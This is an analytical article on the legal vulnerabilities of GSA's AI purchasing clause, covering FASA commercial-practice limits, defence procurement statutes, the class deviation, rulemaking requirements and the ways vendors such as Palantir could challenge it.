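The argument fits the neutrality rules better. If officials used federal contracts to change how a model answers the public, they would be regulating speech outside government under the guise of a purchase. GSA weakened that argument in October by cutting most of those rules. No court is known to have applied the doctrine to a clause on AI purchases, but Palantir would probably lose on the data terms.

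### What FASA allows

Congress passed FASA in 1994 to let the government buy commercial products more as private customers do. Section 8002 required the FAR to list the clauses that agencies could use for such purchases. The list was to contain, "to the maximum extent practicable", only clauses that implement a law or executive order, or that are consistent with standard commercial practice. A similar limit covers clauses that prime contractors must pass on to commercial suppliers.

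Palantir sued the Army under FASA in 2016 for planning to develop an intelligence system without properly considering commercial products, and an appeals court ruled for the company in 2018. That case concerned whether the Army had looked at the commercial market, so it does not settle what clauses a commercial contract may contain.

*CGI Federal v. United States* (2015) concerned the government's Medicare agency, which wanted to hire auditors through GSA's Schedule on terms that could delay their payment by months. The Federal Circuit, the appeals court for most government contract disputes, held that the FAR's ban on terms inconsistent with customary commercial practice applied to Schedule orders, and that the payment terms violated it. GSA therefore can't avoid the ban merely because the AI clause is in a Schedule contract.

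The ban has exceptions. When the court decided *CGI Federal*, the FAR let agencies waive it under their own procedures, and GSA could try to justify its clause that way. GSA can also defend many terms individually:

| Requirement | GSA's best defence | Palantir's chances under FASA |
|---|---|---|
| No training on government data | Model companies already promise this to most business customers | Poor |
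| Reasonable efforts toward accurate answers, and payment of decommissioning costs | Executive Order 14319 requires terms on truthfulness and on these costs | Poor |
| Limits on foreign control | OMB's policy favours American AI, though a policy memo is neither a statute nor an executive order | Fair |
| Flowdown to the model company | Congress wanted AI contracts to cover data held by subcontractors | Fair |
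| Override of the vendor's usage policy | Agencies need uniform terms, but no order or statute clearly requires this one | Good |

These estimates are rough because no court is known to have compared the clause with customary practice in the AI market, and because that market is young and its customs change. A judge would need evidence of what large private customers negotiate, which may differ from the standard terms on an AI company's website.

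The US Chamber of Commerce also made Palantir's commercial argument. In the spring, Richards argued on its behalf that making the prime contractor responsible for its AI suppliers was "misaligned with commercial practice." GSA kept that responsibility in October, so this remains Palantir's best legal argument. But it is better suited to removing particular terms than to getting the whole clause withdrawn.

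GSA's own regulations may also conflict. The July text that Koses approved required officers to include only applicable clauses from a list of GSA clauses in commercial purchases, but let them use other GSA clauses at their discretion, within the FAR's limits. The AI clause was not on the list. Unless GSA added it in September, which is unconfirmed, one part of the regulations makes the clause mandatory while another treats it as optional.

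### Defence orders and section 1824

Military offices that buy through GSA must still follow defence purchasing law. Palantir said the clause conflicted with limits on the clauses that defence agencies may require, and with prohibitions on "demanding proprietary IP rights as a condition of contract award".

The argument about required clauses appears to involve section 1824 of the defence authorization act for fiscal 2026, which restricts the contract clauses that the Pentagon can make contractors pass down to suppliers of commercial products. According to Alston & Bird, speakers at the July session told GSA that the AI clause was in tension with that section. The firm listed this among the complaints about flowdown.

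If a military hospital orders the software firm's case-management platform through the Schedule, the GSA clause requires the firm to pass the terms on to the model company. But the model company sells a commercial service, and section 1824 is meant to protect such services from extra clauses. GSA could answer that Congress was restricting the Pentagon and that this flowdown comes from GSA's contract. A court might reject that answer because it would let the Pentagon avoid the limit by ordering through GSA. Section 1824's exceptions are unconfirmed, as is whether it covers orders under another agency's contract.

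Even if Palantir is right, the conflict affects only defence orders. GSA could resolve it by making the flowdown optional for those orders, and a civilian benefits agency could keep the clause as it is.

The intellectual property argument has become weaker since August. A defence statute forbids the Pentagon from requiring companies to give up certain rights to win a contract, but it mainly protects technical data, such as design documents, and its definition of that data excludes computer software. Under separate defence regulations, officials must generally buy commercial software under its usual licence. This supports Palantir's objection to overriding vendors' terms, though there are exceptions for licences that conflict with federal law or don't meet the user's needs.

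In October, GSA also removed contractors' underlying Background Data from what the government owns. A court probably wouldn't object much to the government owning prompts and answers, because the software firm did not create the case files. The rule on custom work is more open to challenge if GSA kept it, as seems likely. A company that improved its own software for a military customer could argue that it should not have to give up the improvement.

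### The conflict with the purchasing overhaul

Palantir also objected to the clause on policy grounds, regardless of whether GSA has the legal authority to impose it. The Trump administration wants fewer purchasing rules and more purchasing through GSA. Palantir said the clause would work against both aims by adding burdens and giving agencies a reason to buy elsewhere.

Koses's memo tells GSA to minimise regulations that are not based in statute or an executive order, essential to sound procurement, or aligned with the new FAR. GSA can defend the neutrality terms as based on Trump's executive order and the data terms as essential to sound procurement. It would have more trouble defending details such as the different trial periods for "major" and "minor" model versions.

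GSA has used the overhaul to add duties before. In April 2026, it created a clause on federal contractors' discrimination related to diversity, equity and inclusion, and required contractors to pass the clause on to subcontractors (GSA, 2026). The administration evidently doesn't treat the overhaul as a ban on new clauses that serve its priorities, which makes Palantir's appeal to those priorities less persuasive.

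Kalaskar suggested in July that any necessary clause should go into the FAR. This was possible because the FAR was already being overhauled. *Federal acquisition overhaul moves from plan to proposed rules* (Wakeman, 2026) reported on the first proposed rules six days after GSA published its June draft. A FAR clause would bind nearly all agencies equally, so vendors could not avoid it by choosing a different contract, and they would not face different wording from each customer. That wider coverage makes it an odd thing for a company to suggest if it objects mainly to the rule's reach. A FAR clause would also take longer, and agencies were already using chatbots.

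### How open the routes outside GSA are

Palantir expected its government customers to use non-GSA contracts for its "most valuable AI-powered commercial solutions". Palantir's threat is credible. In August 2025, the Army announced an agreement with the company that consolidated 75 existing contracts and is worth up to $10 billion over ten years. A year later, nine days after the comment deadline, *Palantir's no-bid pipeline just got bigger* (Wakeman, 2026) reported on a $244 million Pentagon memo. In it, the Pentagon skipped the FAR's process for justifying a purchase without competition and urged agencies to find ways to work with the company.

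These deals are poor evidence about other vendors, because few companies have customers willing to bypass the usual process for them. The software firm in the example probably relies on the Schedule because it can't afford to compete for a separate contract with every agency. It might leave the platform's summary button out of its offer. The agency would then get less capable software, and GSA would see no drop in sales.

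Smaller vendors can also sell through SEWP, a large NASA technology contract that other agencies may order from. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement reported that NASA had announced more than 2,000 awards under the newest version, with orders from November 1, 2026, to October 31, 2036. Ordering opened less than two weeks after GSA's clause took effect. A company with contracts under both programmes could choose to sell its AI products through NASA's.

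Trump's consolidation order limits this route too, because it gives GSA a larger role in managing governmentwide technology contracts. If GSA took over SEWP, it could add the AI clause there. Agencies must also include terms on the "Unbiased AI Principles" wherever they buy an LLM, so leaving GSA's contracts would not free a vendor from all of these obligations.

Early signs don't show vendors leaving GSA in large numbers. Four days after the clause took effect, Konkel (2026) reported in *(US)AI becomes GSA's first direct OneGov contract with a small business* that a Maryland AI company had agreed to discounts running until September 2028. Anthropic's expanded deal followed within days. Neither contract has been confirmed to contain the AI clause, and companies that decide not to sell through GSA are unlikely to announce it. The products that vendors remove from their Schedule contracts will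 be better evidence.

### What the class deviation changed

By issuing the clause as a class deviation, GSA gave instructions to its own contracting officers. A company has to follow the clause only once it is in the company's contract. GSA's July regulations set out when that may happen:

| Situation | What the contracting officer may or must do |
|---|---|
| GSA invites offers on or after October 19 | Must include the clause if it applies to the purchase |
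| GSA invited offers earlier but signs the contract on or after October 19 | May include it |
| GSA has already signed the contract | May add it "with appropriate consideration" |

"Consideration" means something of value given in exchange, such as a higher price or a longer contract. If an officer asked the software firm to accept the clause halfway through an order, the firm could ask to be paid for the extra work. Speakers in July wanted GSA to go further and offer phase-in periods, price adjustments or an exemption for existing contracts.

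Schedule sellers have less bargaining power than the table implies. According to Jenner & Block's *AI for GSA Contractors* (2026), they must accept a mass modification within 60 days, although GSA allowed 90 for an earlier refresh. Venable warned that officers can grant exceptions but often refuse. If a seller hasn't accepted, GSA may also decline to extend its contract or to approve changes it wants, such as adding a product, and the seller may lose its place in the catalogue.

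The deviation may also have needed approval from outside GSA. Under the overhauled FAR, the council that oversees the regulation must approve class deviations, except those needed to carry out "agency-specific executive or statutory direction", according to Commerce Department (2025) guidance. GSA calls its clause a deviation from its own regulations, which would not obviously need the council's approval. If the clause also departs from the FAR's rules for commercial products, as Palantir's FASA argument implies, GSA may have needed that approval. Whether GSA sought it is unconfirmed.

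### What formal rulemaking would add

A purchasing statute, 41 U.S.C. 1707, generally requires an agency to publish a procurement regulation or policy for comment, and then wait before using it, if it would have a significant effect outside the agency or a significant cost for contractors. GSA would struggle to argue that this requirement doesn't cover the clause, because Koses described GSA's regulations as having a "significant effect beyond the internal operating procedures of GSA".

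GSA's reliance on informal rulemaking in March left it very vulnerable to challenge, and Pullin and colleagues listed this among industry's main criticisms. GSA largely addressed the problem by taking comments on the June draft for 47 days and waiting until October to make the clause mandatory. The statute normally requires at least 30 days for comments and 60 days between publication and the effective date.

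A challenger could still argue that companies never had a chance to comment on what GSA adopted. Most of the changes narrowed the June draft in ways that commenters had requested, and courts usually allow that. But the adopted clause covers document tools, and a company that sold a word processor with a writing assistant had good reason to think the June draft exempted its product, so it may have seen no need to comment. This looks like one of the better procedural objections, though it would help only sellers of such tools.

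A full rulemaking would make GSA explain its choices. Nobody outside the agency can now be sure why it denied open-weight models the foreign-control exemption or set the decommissioning cap at 25%. Courts can set aside an agency's decision as arbitrary if the agency gives no reasoned explanation. According to Will, Palantir called it "irrational" to hold a platform company responsible for another company's model. GSA could defend that choice more easily if it had published its reasons.

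Rulemaking could also force GSA to revisit smaller terms. GSA's regulations forbid it to require a certification from a contractor unless a separate statute allows it. If the October clause kept the March requirement to certify the deletion of government data, GSA's administrator may need to approve a written justification for it.

A final regulation would also have more legal force. Since the 1963 case *G. L. Christian & Associates v. United States*, courts have sometimes read a mandatory clause into a contract when an official left it out. The clause must rest on a binding regulation and reflect an important purchasing policy. A court would be less likely to read in a clause that exists only in a deviation. If a contracting officer forgets GSA's AI clause today, the software firm can probably assume that it doesn't apply.

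### How a company could challenge the clause

The software firm could first protest to GSA before the deadline for offers, and choose whether the contracting officer or a more independent GSA official decides the case. The process is quick and fairly cheap, but neither official is likely to declare the agency's own clause unlawful. The firm could instead go to the Government Accountability Office, a congressional watchdog that can recommend changes to a purchase.

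The US Court of Federal Claims could order GSA to stop using the clause in a particular purchase. But a company usually loses the right to challenge the terms if it submits an offer without objecting first. A Schedule seller that accepts the mass modification and then sues would have a similar problem.

In *Percipient.ai v. United States* (2025), the Federal Circuit limited such suits to actual or prospective bidders and ruled against an AI company that wanted to supply part of a larger system. A model company that sells only through contractors like the software firm probably could not sue there, even though the clause is aimed partly at its conduct. Palantir could sue more easily because it sells directly to the government.

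A trade association might prefer to challenge the whole deviation in an ordinary federal court, as opponents of the vaccine mandate did. The government would probably reply that the dispute belongs in the Court of Federal Claims. It could also argue that the case is premature because a rulemaking is still to come, but that argument gets weaker the longer GSA uses the clause without starting a rulemaking.

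For many vendors, a lawsuit isn't worthwhile, because it would antagonise a major customer and a win might lead GSA to reissue the same clause with a better explanation. A company that objects to one expensive term is better off waiting for the rulemaking or negotiating that term in its own contract.

### The reception in October

GSA had won some goodwill by July, when an unnamed industry executive told Federal News Network that the agency had listened and had changed its process as well as the rule (*GSA praised for initial changes to AI draft regs*, 2026). The final text, issued in October, was better received. Most of those who spoke publicly saw it as an improvement, including some who had wanted stronger protection for government data and some who had wanted fewer burdens on vendors.

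The Alliance for Digital Innovation was the most cautious industry source that Will quoted. Its executive director, Ross Nodurft, said the group was still working through the "implications". In the quoted remarks, he did not name the provisions that worried it. The most likely candidates are the terms that GSA kept despite industry's objections, especially the prime contractor's responsibility for its suppliers.

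Palantir, Nvidia and Microsoft gave Will no comment. Nvidia had the most reason to be satisfied, because GSA adopted much of its proposal. Palantir had less reason, and may still hold its legal objections despite its silence. A company considering a lawsuit or negotiating privately with GSA would also have little reason to comment.

By the end of November, GSA had apparently not begun the rulemaking. No court is known to have ruled on the clause, and whether anyone has filed a protest or lawsuit is unconfirmed. The first challenge could come from a much smaller company than Palantir, if a contracting officer adds the clause to a contract the company needs to win and its model supplier refuses to agree to the terms.
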